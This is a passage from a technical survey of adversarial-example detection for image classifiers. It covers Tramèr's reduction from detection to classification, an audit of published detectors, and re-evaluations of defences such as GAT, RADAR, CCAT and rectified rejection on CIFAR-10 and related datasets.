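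Limits proved for all classifiers, including slow ones, therefore also apply to detectors. For example, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved that in certain tasks high clean accuracy implies low robust accuracy at some budget ε. By Theorem 4, the same trade-off holds for detectors at 2ε. Tramèr's paper gives ε/2 here, but a detector robust at ε/2 would yield a classifier robust only at ε/4, so the theorem supports 2ε. Results that assume limited computing power do not carry over this way.

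Tramèr argues that the robust classifier in Theorem 4 would be surprising even though nobody could run it. Human vision already suggests that robust classification is possible, but the theorem gives an explicit recipe that uses the same training data, and nobody knows how to get that much robustness from extra computing time. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had proved that robust classification needs more data in one artificial task, whatever the computing power. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 could already reach 100% robust accuracy on its own training images, so its weakness was in generalising to new ones. The classifier in Theorem 4 has the further disadvantage that it can use its unlimited computing time only to classify inputs, not to train.

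Later results weaken part of this reply. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to the results. Their best network used 300 million synthetic images and more computing power than earlier work, and beat the previous record by about three points. They estimated that even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. By that estimate, both data and computing power limit robustness.

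Wu, Song and colleagues report a similar result in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). When they trained a large network five times as long, its robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 72.2% to 75.0%. A smaller network scored 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack when trained only on CIFAR-10's photographs, and 73.8% when trained with nine synthetic images for every real one. The generators that produce such images learn from CIFAR-10's photographs, so developers are in effect using computing power to make training data. This makes Tramèr's distinction between data and computing power less clear than it seemed in 2022.

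These gains are still modest. Several of the detectors Tramèr examined would imply improvements of 20 to 45 points, and nothing in this later work suggests that computing time could produce gains that large. The argument is much weaker against a detector that would imply only a small improvement.

There is less evidence about computing time spent classifying each input, which is the kind Theorem 4 uses. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, excludes models that run an optimisation for each image, because they are hard to attack reliably, so its rankings cannot be used to check whether such models do better.

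The search in Theorem 4 may also be easier than in the worst case. It needs to find only one accepted image near x̂, and any accepted image there has the correct class if the detector is as robust as its designers believe. Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attacks used gradients to find images that detectors accept, without an exhaustive search. Someone with a truly robust detector could try the same method and might obtain a strong classifier with a reasonable amount of computation. If the method instead found accepted images with the wrong class, it would have broken the detector. An incomplete search is riskier in Theorem 5, because the detector has to establish that no image of another class lies nearby, and missing one could leave an attack undetected.

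### The audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr used Theorem 4 to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he compared the robust accuracy with detection that the published results suggest at a budget ε to the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at ε/2. If the detector's figure is higher, either its designers have made an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification or a strong enough attack would lower the figure.

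Most of the papers reported error rates for the detector and the classifier separately. Tramèr combined them with the bound described earlier, which adds the detector's false-positive and false-negative rates to the classifier's error on clean images. For example, a detector by Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues (2021) flagged up to 20% of clean CIFAR-10 images and missed up to 19% of attacked ones at an ℓ2 budget of 4. The classifier got 5% of clean images wrong, which brings the sum to 44%, so the system's robust accuracy with detection would be at least 56%. The best classifier reached 10% robust accuracy at half that budget. Because the bound is pessimistic, the implied figure may be even higher than 56%, which would make the comparison look worse for the detector.

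Eight of the 14 detectors had results on CIFAR-10: Raghuram's detector, GAT, and the detectors of Feinman et al. (2017), Lee et al. (2018), Li et al. (2019), Miller et al. (2019), Roth et al. (2019), and Ma and Liu (2019).

| Detector | Budget ε | Implied robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | ℓ∞ 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Roth | ℓ∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
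| Lee | ℓ∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Li | ℓ∞ 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| GAT | ℓ2 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Feinman | ℓ2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller | ℓ2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | ℓ2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |

The detector of Miller and colleagues has one of the largest gaps. An ℓ2 budget of 2.9, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts every colour value by about 13 steps out of 255. If the detector really achieved 75% robust accuracy at that budget, Theorem 4 would yield a classifier with the same robust accuracy at half the budget, 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr could find reached 30% at 1.45, so a fairly simple test for unusual inputs would have more than doubled the record in robust classification, though Miller and colleagues did not present it as such an advance.

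Across the audit, the figures in 12 of the 14 cases also implied a classifier well beyond the best one known, and none of the papers mentioned it. Tramèr compares this to one of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's warning signs of a mistaken mathematical breakthrough, which is that the method seems to prove something much stronger that its authors never discuss. The two exceptions were Roth's detector and one by Susmit Jha and colleagues (2019) for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. The figures for Jha's detector implied a robust accuracy of at least 30%, against 55% for the best known classifier.

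Raghuram's detector was also tested on MNIST, at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could often replace a 3 with a real, unaltered 5 from the dataset. No detector can reject that image as an attack on the 3 and also accept it as a clean 5. Yet the published error rates, which came from adaptive attacks, implied a robust accuracy with detection of at least 74%, so those attacks must have missed even this simple replacement.

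Most of the other papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. Some of the researchers might reply that they had only claimed to catch the attacks they tested. Their results would then not imply a breakthrough, but they would also be little evidence of security against an attacker who knows about the detector.

A detector can also pass the audit and still be weak, so the audit can give reason to doubt a detector but can't show that it works. Roth's detector passed, but it was among the thirteen defences that *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* had already defeated. Its implied figure of 66% was plausible but wrong.

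### Certified defences

A comparison of certified defences does not depend on the choice of attack. Huan Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier with a certified robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. By Theorem 5, an inefficient detector could reach 39% at 8/255. Fatemeh Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) adapted earlier certified training to allow rejection, and their practical certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice these budgets, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

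Tramèr takes the close match as evidence that, with current techniques, detection can handle about twice the perturbation budget that classification can. At the same budget of 8/255, the certified detector reached 37% and the certified classifier 33%, so the option to reject inputs added four points.

The match between 37% and 39% is limited evidence, because it covers only two defences and may reflect how much related certification methods can prove rather than how robust the defences are. A certificate can be hard to compute even for a robust classifier, so certified figures are far below empirical ones. At 4/255, the best certified result was 39%, while the best adversarially trained classifier scored 79% under attack. Theorem 5 is consistent with a detector that scores close to 79% at 8/255.

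Certified classifiers offer one practical way to carry out Theorem 5. A certificate proves that the class stays the same everywhere within ε/2 of an image, so the system can accept the images it can certify and reject the rest. This requires no search, but the system also rejects robust images that the method fails to certify.

### Do today's classifiers change the verdict?

The audit compares detectors with the best classifiers of its time, and classifiers have improved since. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255, the best network in Rebuffi's 2021 paper trained without external data has a robust accuracy of 64.6%. In a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues is first, with a robust accuracy of 73.7% and a clean accuracy of 93.7%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, also ranks it first.

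Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the most robust model is too high. It is the accuracy of a modified version of Bartoldson's network under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks that RobustBench uses. A stronger attack adapted to the modification reduced the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, which is not on the leaderboard, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 86.06% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is therefore about 74% to 75%.

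The audit needs robust accuracies at other budgets, and these results bound them, because a classifier's robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows. Lee's detector implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, and Li's implies one with 80% at 13/255. Both classifiers would still be breakthroughs, because the vision transformer scores below 75% even at the smaller budget of 8/255. GAT implies 90% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.85, where the vision transformer must score below the 86% it reaches at a smaller budget. Ma and Liu's detector implies 96% at 2/255. The ℓ∞ version of the vision transformer scores lower than that even on clean images. The ℓ2 version scores 97% on clean images, so it could lose at most one point under attack and still match the implied classifier.

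The limits are inconclusive for Miller's and Raghuram's detectors, but the gaps are 45 and 46 points, and the record at 8/255 has risen by about ten points since 2021. Feinman's detector implies 43% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.35, only seven points above the classifier in the audit, so a similar rise at that budget would close the gap.

Results on ImageNet have changed more. Tramèr used adversarially trained classifiers from 2019, which had 55% robust accuracy at 1/255. The most robust classifiers now reach almost 60% at 4/255, and according to Bunzel the ten most robust have an average clean accuracy of 78%. If accuracy fell evenly as the budget grew, they would have about 73% at 1/255, more than the 68% that Ma and Liu's detector implies. Two other detectors, by Weilin Xu and colleagues (2018) and Tao Yu and colleagues (2019), implied robust accuracies 13 and 2 points above those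 of the classifiers in the audit, and today's classifiers may well have caught up with both. The detector of Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) implies 76% at 5/255, which is still far above what today's classifiers achieve.

So of the 12 detectors that failed the audit, perhaps three (Feinman's, Xu's and Yu's) would no longer imply a classifier more robust than the current record. This does not make their figures more reliable. It only means that the comparison no longer gives a reason to doubt them. The comparison may also be unfair, because the theorem preserves the amount of training data, and today's leading classifiers train on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images that the older detectors never had. Among RobustBench entries that use no additional images, the best has 58.1% robust accuracy at 8/255.

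Further progress may also have a ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered within 8/255 to fool their best network, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original class, including a horse that people no longer agreed was a horse. The researchers put human accuracy on attacked images at around 90%, close to the level at which their fitted curves flatten. By Theorem 4, a detector with more than 90% accuracy at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier that outperforms people at 8/255.

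### Later uses of the theorem

Researchers have mostly used the theorem to cast doubt on detectors, but *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used it to build a defence. The paper studies transduction, in which the system sees a batch of unlabelled test images, possibly already attacked, and can train on them before answering. The defence applies the rejection rule from Theorem 5 with a smaller radius, ε/3.

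Their theorem assumes that some classifier in the chosen family makes no errors at a budget of 2ε/3, whereas the earlier guarantee for transduction alone assumes one that makes none at 2ε. For the same separation between classes, the combination can therefore withstand changes three times as large. The number of training examples it needs also grows linearly with the complexity of the classifier family, whereas their bound for rejection alone grows exponentially. The guarantee is incomplete because the procedure may fail to find any classifier that meets its conditions.

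On CIFAR-10, a practical version reached 73.9% at 8/255 against an adaptive attack that Palumbo and colleagues designed for it. They conclude that this result passes Tramèr's check because it is below 79%, the best classifier's score at 4/255. The 79% was only the record at the time, though they describe it as a theoretical upper bound. It also came from a much larger network. Theirs had only 44.8% robust accuracy at 8/255 after ordinary adversarial training. In addition, Tramèr proved the theorem for a fixed detector, while their detector changes with the images it receives. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that their attack was strong enough.

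*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) applies the theorem to model theft, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it inputs and recording its answers. To do this efficiently, the attacker needs inputs like those the model was trained on. The paper argues that an attacker who could robustly recognise such inputs, and already had labels for them, could build a classifier without stealing one. This goes beyond the theorem, which covers small changes to clean inputs, not unfamiliar inputs in general.

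## Detectors that are themselves adversarially trained

The detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017 were trained on fixed sets of attacked images. Several groups have since trained detectors on attacks generated anew during training, as adversarial training does with classifiers. These detectors are much harder to evade than ordinary ones. But some of the published results are implausibly good, and the more carefully tested detectors have protected systems no better than an adversarially trained classifier would.

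### One detector for each class

Yin, Kolouri and Rohde developed *GAT*, also called asymmetrical adversarial training, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020. It trains a separate detector for each class. The dog detector, for example, learns to accept clean photographs of dogs and to reject photographs of anything else, however an attacker alters them within the budget. If h_k is the detector for class k and θ_k its weights, the objective is:

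min over θ_k of E over x in class k [ L(h_k(x), "accept") ] + E over x in other classes [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h_k(x + δ), "reject") ]

The maximisation is the same as in ordinary adversarial training, but it applies only to images the detector should reject, which is the asymmetry in the method's name. To pass off a cat as a dog, an attacker has to get the dog detector to accept an image that is not a dog, so the detector trains on attacks that start from such images.

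This design does not require a boundary between an image and its altered copy, as the "attack" label did. The dog detector should reject both a cat and an altered cat, and the cat detector has no training target for the altered cat.

There are two ways to use the detectors. In integrated detection, an ordinary classifier chooses the class, and only the detector for that class scores the image. If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the dog detector's score is below a threshold, the system rejects the image. Generative classification uses no separate classifier. It chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. It is called generative because it treats each detector as a model of how likely an image is among members of its class.

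The system gives a wrong answer only if the detector for a wrong class accepts the image, so if the detectors were fully robust, it would not matter that the ordinary classifier is easy to fool. But CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes for each image, and the attacker needs only one of their detectors to fail. If each of the nine failed on a different 5% of images, the attacker would succeed on 45%. Good results for individual detectors therefore don't guarantee a robust system. Training also takes more computation as the number of classes grows, because each class needs its own adversarially trained detector.

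### The re-evaluation of GAT

Yin, Kolouri and Rohde tested their method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran standard attacks on the detectors separately and an adaptive attack on the complete system, and reported competitive results. The ICLR abstract of *GAT* describes a "performance guarantee" against norm-bounded attackers, but the defence is not certified, so its robustness figures depend on the attacks used in testing.

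Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry re-evaluated it in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They thought its designers seemed to have done everything right, and initially expected it to withstand their attacks. They tested the CIFAR-10 detectors that the designers had released, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a false-positive rate of 5%:

| Use of the detectors | Robust accuracy under the original attack | Robust accuracy after re-evaluation |
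|---|---|---|
| Integrated detection | 30% | 11% |
| Generative classification | 55% | 37% |

The original attack used full knowledge of the defence, but the quantity it maximised did not quite match the attacker's goal. The attack could increase that quantity without getting any closer to a wrong answer that the system would accept, which wasted part of the budget. A good test attack should maximise a quantity whose increase always makes success more likely.

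The remaining 11% and 37% are probably close to the true values, because doubling the number of attack steps and restarting from ten random points lowered the accuracy by only about one more point. As with other robust networks, when an attack could change an image without limit to raise a detector's score, the result looked like a member of that detector's class.

Adversarial training thus gave the detectors some robustness, which nearly all the 2017 detectors lacked. But 37% is less than plain adversarial training achieves without refusing any inputs. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network scored 45.8%, though against a weaker attack. A footnote in a later version of *GAT* refers readers to the re-evaluation. GAT's published results at a larger ℓ2 budget were also among those that failed Tramèr's audit.

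Integrated detection probably did worse because it doesn't use the detector for the correct class. To get a cat image classified as a dog, an attacker has to fool an ordinary classifier, which is easy, and then the dog detector. In generative classification, the attacker has to fool the dog detector and also raise its score above the cat detector's.

The re-evaluation suggests that the training attacks may have been too narrow as well. Detectors for the wrong classes were trained to give attacked images low scores, but the detector for the correct class was not trained to give them high scores. Tramèr and his co-authors proposed adversarially training all the detectors on every image. That would bring GAT close to ordinary adversarial training, because each detector would learn to accept attacked images of its own class, so the highest score would tend to indicate the correct class.

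### Comparing the two labels with fresh attacks

*Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (Joe, Hamm and colleagues, 2020) also uses an extra class for attacked images, but generates new attacks against the current network for every batch. The network maps each image to a point in a high-dimensional space, where each class has a fixed centre. The system assigns the image to the class with the nearest centre, or rejects it if it is too far from that centre.

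The space also has a centre for attacked images. If an attack during training gets an image accepted as the wrong class, the training program labels the altered image "attack", and the network learns to move such images towards that centre. If the attack fails, the altered image keeps its correct label.

For comparison, Joe and colleagues trained a version with the same network design and refusal rule to give every attacked image its correct label. They also tested two adversarially trained classifiers, one trained with Mądry and colleagues' method and one with TRADES, both set to refuse low-confidence images. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, with all systems set to refuse 1% of clean images. The success rate covers only images that the system accepted and classified correctly before the attack.

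| Defence | Success of the adaptive attack | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 55% | 87% |
| Correct and "attack" labels | 40% | 84% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method, refusing low confidence | 44% | 87% |
| TRADES, refusing low confidence | 40% | 83% |

Within this design, the "attack" label reduced the attack success rate by 15 percentage points. This is better evidence for the label than Alatawi's network intrusion experiment, which lacked this comparison. But the finished detector only matched a TRADES classifier that was not designed as a detector. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong class, attacks succeeded 11% of the time against the TRADES classifier and 19% against the detector.

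The test attacks also ran for 1,000 steps, compared with 20 in training. They still used the same basic method, so a different kind of attack might lower these figures further, as happened with GAT.

### RADAR

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper argue in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* that developers should leave the classifier alone and adversarially train only the detector. Their method, RADAR, uses an ordinary classifier f and a second network g that labels images "clean" or "attack". In effect, it trains the detector's weights φ on this objective:

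min over φ of E [ L(g(x), "clean") + L(g(x + δ*), "attack") ]

The perturbation δ* is optimised to make both f misclassify the input and g label it "clean". Gong and colleagues' detector used the same two labels but learned from stored images, whereas RADAR recomputes δ* in every batch against the current detector.

They tested six standard network designs, three VGGs and three ResNets, both as classifiers and as detectors. The datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 ImageNet classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. They first trained each detector on ordinary PGD images and then retrained it with RADAR. The table gives averages over the six designs against OPGD, the adaptive attack that RADAR uses in training. An attack succeeded if it fooled the classifier and passed a detector set to flag 5% of clean images.

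| Dataset | AUC before | AUC after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84% | 1% |
| SVHN | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |

Before RADAR, the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 on ordinary PGD images. An AUC close to zero against the adaptive attack means the detectors scored attacked images as less likely to be adversarial than clean ones. After RADAR, the attack's highest success rate in the main tests was 6%, against one VGG detector on CIFAR-10. Most detectors also worked almost as well when Lapid, Dubin and Sipper paired them with classifiers that had not been used in the detectors' training.

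They conclude that RADAR involves no trade-off with clean accuracy because the classifier stays the same. But the detector can still reject clean images. If a classifier is right on 94% of clean images and the detector flags 5%, the complete system answers correctly on only about 89%. That loss of about five points is not much smaller than the average loss of 7.6 points Bunzel found for adversarially trained classifiers. A detector with an AUC near 1 could use a stricter threshold and lose less, if its AUC stays that high against stronger attacks.

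Training RADAR also takes a lot of compute. It uses 100 attack steps per batch, each involving both networks, whereas Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on one network. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper limited ImageNet to 50 classes for this reason.

### Were RADAR's test attacks strong enough?

RADAR's final tests used three attacks. PGD ignores the detector, OPGD is the attack used in training, and SPGD is a close relative of OPGD from the same 2021 paper by Oliver Bryniarski and colleagues. In the main tests, all three had the same budget as the training attacks, so they were no stronger than the attack the detectors were trained to resist. Several results suggest that the final attacks missed perturbations that would have succeeded.

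On ImageNet, a system with a ResNet-18 detector had an accuracy of 70.2% on clean images, 68.6% under OPGD and 61.1% under PGD. OPGD takes account of the detector, yet it did less damage than PGD, which ignores it. An attacker who knows about the detector can still use PGD, so a good adaptive evaluation should never give a higher accuracy than PGD does. During retraining, the detector became better at recognising OPGD images, but its AUC on PGD images fell from 1.00 to 0.95.

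Detection also generally improved as the attacker's budget grew. Worst-case detection cannot improve with a larger budget, because the attacker can still make any of the smaller changes. The attacks must therefore have missed small changes that would have worked better. One possible reason is that each step could move a colour value by 0.03, almost half the budget of 16/255, which may be too coarse to find subtle changes.

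Lapid, Dubin and Sipper also tracked individual attacks. Before RADAR, the attacks reached their goal within a few steps. Afterwards they stalled early, which the researchers interpret as a sign of robustness. Attacks can also stall because of gradient masking, where the network's gradients are misleading but successful perturbations still exist. Running attacks from other starting points or with other objectives would help distinguish the two.

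Tramèr's theorem gives another reason for doubt. On CIFAR-10, RADAR's VGG-13 classifier got 5.8% of clean images wrong, its detector was set to flag 5%, and fewer than 1% of adaptive attacks succeeded. If no stronger attack exists, the system has a robust accuracy with detection of at least 88% at 16/255. By the theorem, that implies a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best known classifiers reach 74% to 75%, and the best one trained without additional images, as RADAR was, reaches 58.1%.

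A comparison with other detectors lists RADAR's "robust accuracy" as 99.8% at 8/255. This can't be robust accuracy with detection, because none of RADAR's classifiers was right on more than 95% of clean images. RADAR clearly teaches a detector to resist OPGD and similar attacks, but its results do not establish how well the detector would resist a stronger attack.

### A verifier trained on correct labels

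Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a related idea more thoroughly in November 2026. Like RADAR, their method keeps an ordinary classifier and adversarially trains a second network, which they call a verifier. But the verifier learns the correct classes of attacked images instead of the label "attack". It starts as a copy of the classifier, and each training update uses new attacks designed to fool both networks. If an altered image of a cat makes the classifier output "dog", the verifier should still output "cat". The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's chosen class.

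The verifier is therefore an adversarially trained classifier that serves as a detector. This connects the two defences more closely than RADAR does, because the network that detects the attack can also classify the image correctly. As is usual with adversarial training, the verifier is less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10 it classified 85.7% of them correctly, compared with 93.4% for the ordinary classifier. The system still uses the ordinary classifier's answers, but the less accurate the verifier is, the more often its answer will differ from a correct one, so a developer has to accept more false alarms or let more attacks through.

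Training used seven attack steps at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The tests used 80 steps at the same budget and added two attack methods that the verifier had not trained on. On CIFAR-10, about 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also passed the verifier, and the result was nearly the same for all three methods. When the threshold allowed only 1% false positives, the verifier caught about 22% of the attacks that fooled the classifier.

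This is still far better than ordinary detectors, which missed 98% to 100% of attacks designed against them. The improvement comes almost entirely from adversarial training. In one comparison, leaving it out raised the share of attacks that got through from 54% to 99.8%. The paper's other main idea was to make training attacks imitate the internal network activity typical of the target class. This helped the verifier on clean images but raised the share of attacks that got through from 51% to 57%.

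Nearly every attack fooled the classifier and 57% of those passed the verifier, so the whole system's robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 is at most about 45%. Mądry and colleagues achieved roughly the same in 2017 without refusing any images, although they used a larger network and a weaker test. The result is also easy to believe, because by Tramèr's theorem it implies a classifier with at most about 45% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the best classifier at that perturbation size had already reached 79% in 2022.

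The verifier gave much less protection outside its training budget. When the attacker had an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, about 96% of successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier also passed the verifier. This budget allows larger changes as well as differently shaped ones, since the training budget limits the ℓ2 length to 1.74 on CIFAR-10. On STL-10, only 38% of successful attacks passed the verifier. The original STL-10 photographs have nine times as many pixels, so the training budget's ℓ2 limit would be about 5.2, well above the attacker's 3.0.

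## Adversarial training that lets the classifier decline to answer

The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far needs a second network to estimate when the first is wrong. A single adversarially trained classifier can both classify images and estimate when it is wrong, because it gives each class a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. The simplest reject option is to leave an image unclassified when the confidence is below a threshold.

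This rule adds little by itself. Chen and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, and tested the result with adaptive attacks at 8/255. The classifier alone had 47.6% robust accuracy. With the threshold, the system had 50.0% robust accuracy with detection and refused 13% of clean images. Several groups have therefore looked for a better way to train the classifier or a better rule for refusing.

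### Confidence that falls as the change grows

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to be confident in the correct class everywhere within the budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that this confidence does not extend sensibly any further, so attacks often succeed just outside the budget. Their method, CCAT, teaches the classifier to become less confident the further an attack moves the image. For an image altered by δ, the training target is:

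target = λ(δ) × correct label + (1 − λ(δ)) × 1/K

λ(δ) = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

Here K is the number of classes, and the correct label assigns a probability of 1 to the right class and 0 to the rest. The exponent ρ, which Stutz and colleagues set to 10, makes the target fall quickly. With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 100% for an unaltered image and 41% when the change uses a tenth of the budget. By half the budget it is practically 10%, the same as for every other class. Training on these targets is meant to keep the classifier's confidence low beyond the budget too, so that the system can refuse larger changes and changes measured by other norms.

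The training attack looks for the perturbation that makes the classifier most confident in a wrong class, because the system would reject a wrong answer with low confidence. Half of each batch is clean images, which keeps the classifier confident on them.

Stutz and colleagues use a two-point example to show why CCAT can preserve clean accuracy. Two clean inputs of different classes lie exactly ε apart, so an attacker can turn either into the other. Adversarial training then gives each input two contradictory labels, and the best classifier it can produce gets the rarer input wrong. CCAT gives the attacked copies a uniform target, which favours neither class, so the clean labels determine the prediction and the classifier gets both inputs right.

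They tested CCAT with seven attacks for each norm, including attacks that maximise confidence in a wrong class, and set the confidence threshold to refuse at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. The adversarially trained classifiers could also refuse low-confidence images, under the same 1% limit. The error rates in the table exclude an image if the system refused every version of it within the budget.

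| Dataset and training | Clean | ℓ∞ 0.03 (training budget) | ℓ∞ 0.06 | ℓ2 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 15.5% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, CCAT | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 2.5% | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% |
| SVHN, CCAT | 2.1% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% |

Both kinds of classifier in the table were trained on half clean and half attacked images. On CIFAR-10, CCAT did slightly worse than the adversarially trained classifier at the training budget and hardly better at twice that budget, but it did much better under the ℓ2 norm. It also did much better under the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), where attacks caused an error rate of 59% instead of 98%. On MNIST, raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the adversarially trained classifier's error from 1.7% to 100%, but CCAT's only from 7.4% to 11.9%.

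A TRADES classifier with a much larger network had lower error rates than CCAT against both ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, at 43.5% and 81.0%, but a higher one against the ℓ2 attack, at 70.9%. So even in the original tests, CCAT's advantage on CIFAR-10 was in clean accuracy and against attacks in norms not used in training.

### Stronger attacks on CCAT

In the original paper's tests on SVHN, the most successful single attack run against CCAT caused errors on 23.6% of images, but all 84 runs together caused errors on 39.1%. For the adversarially trained classifier, the two figures were close, at 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues concluded that CCAT was harder to attack, but each run had evidently missed many perturbations that worked, so other attacks might find more.

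In 2023, Chen and colleagues tried another attack that also maximised confidence in a wrong class, but targeted each wrong class separately and used several step sizes. The table shows robust accuracy with detection under this attack and under the main attack from the CCAT paper.

| Dataset | Training budget, original attack | Training budget, new attack | Larger budget, original attack | Larger budget, new attack |
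|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.3 and 0.4) | 88.5% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN (8/255 and 16/255) | 64.1% | 45.3% | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (8/255 and 16/255) | 43.7% | 27.7% | 38.2% | 8.8% |

At 16/255, a classifier trained with Mądry and colleagues' method scored 11.7% on SVHN and 10.8% on CIFAR-10 without refusing any inputs. CCAT's protection against larger changes therefore disappeared on both photo datasets, though it remained on MNIST. Chen and colleagues used only ℓ∞ attacks, so they did not test the more striking ℓ2 and ℓ1 results.

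*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a comparison that shows the same weakness. A CCAT classifier correctly classified 51.7% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images it accepted under PGD, and 34.2% under an attack that tried the wrong classes one at a time. The same change of attack lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier with a different rejection rule by less than two percentage points.

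### Predicting whether the answer is right

Pang and colleagues designed their own rejector to look for wrong answers and leave correctly classified attacks alone.

They began with an ideal measure they call true confidence, which is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. If the classifier gives an altered image of a cat 70% for "dog" and 20% for "cat", its ordinary confidence is 70% but its true confidence is 20%. When the ordinary confidence is above one half, true confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. It is above one half if the answer is right, because it equals the ordinary confidence, and below one half if the answer is wrong, because another class has more than half of the probability.

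Nobody can compute true confidence without knowing the correct class, so rectified rejection trains the classifier to estimate it. A small extra network reads the classifier's internal features and outputs a number A between 0 and 1, and the system multiplies the confidence by A:

rectified confidence = confidence × A(x)

For the altered cat, A should be 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, which brings 70% down to 20%. For a correct answer, A should be 1. The extra network learns to produce these values from the attacked images used in adversarial training, while the classifier learns to label the same images. The two share most of their layers, so this takes little extra computation.

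Pang and colleagues proved that the separation still holds if A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ). For a right answer, A is at least 1 − ξ/2, so the rectified confidence is above one half. For a wrong answer, the true confidence is at most 1 minus the confidence, and the error in A adds at most ξ/2 times the confidence, so the rectified confidence stays below one half. With ξ = 0.1, the rule works for every image with a confidence above 53%.

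This assumes that A is accurate on the attacked image itself, so it is not a certificate. An attacker can search for images where A is wrong, and the system cannot check whether it is. Pang and colleagues estimated how hard A is to learn by treating it as a classification task. Accuracy to ξ = 0.1 corresponds to about 20 classes, which led them to expect that 70% to 90% of CIFAR test images would meet the condition. For attacked images, they suggested using the success rate of certified classifiers as a guide. That rate is much lower, and by this guide the rejector is about as hard to secure as a classifier, much as Tramèr would predict.

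Rectified confidence improved accuracy only slightly in their experiments. They set the threshold to refuse at most 5% of correctly classified images and measured accuracy on the images the system accepted. Under a ten-step PGD attack, accuracy was 57.2% with ordinary confidence and 58.4% with rectified confidence. It would have been 88.8% with true confidence. To do much better, the extra network would often have to recognise that an altered image shows a cat when the classifier labels it a dog, which is close to classifying it correctly.

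They also reported 84.3% accuracy on accepted images under AutoAttack, but this is a much easier test. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the classifier, so the rejector only had to tell untouched images from attacked ones. The attack also did not target the rejector.

In an adaptive test, the C&W attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 3.28 to evade both the classifier and the rejector, compared with 0.87 to evade the classifier alone. Pang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the altered image's rectified confidence exceeded that of the median training image. A system with this threshold would refuse about half of clean images. A usable system would need a lower threshold, which an attacker could pass with smaller changes. The comparison with two other rejectors is more informative because the same rule applied to all three, and evading the other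 two took changes of 2.42 and 2.70.

### Penalising the rejection of small changes

CCAT's readiness to refuse tiny changes follows from its training target, which drops below half for the correct class after a small fraction of the budget. To penalise such refusals, Chen and colleagues proposed charging for them according to the size r of the change. They used two kinds of charge:

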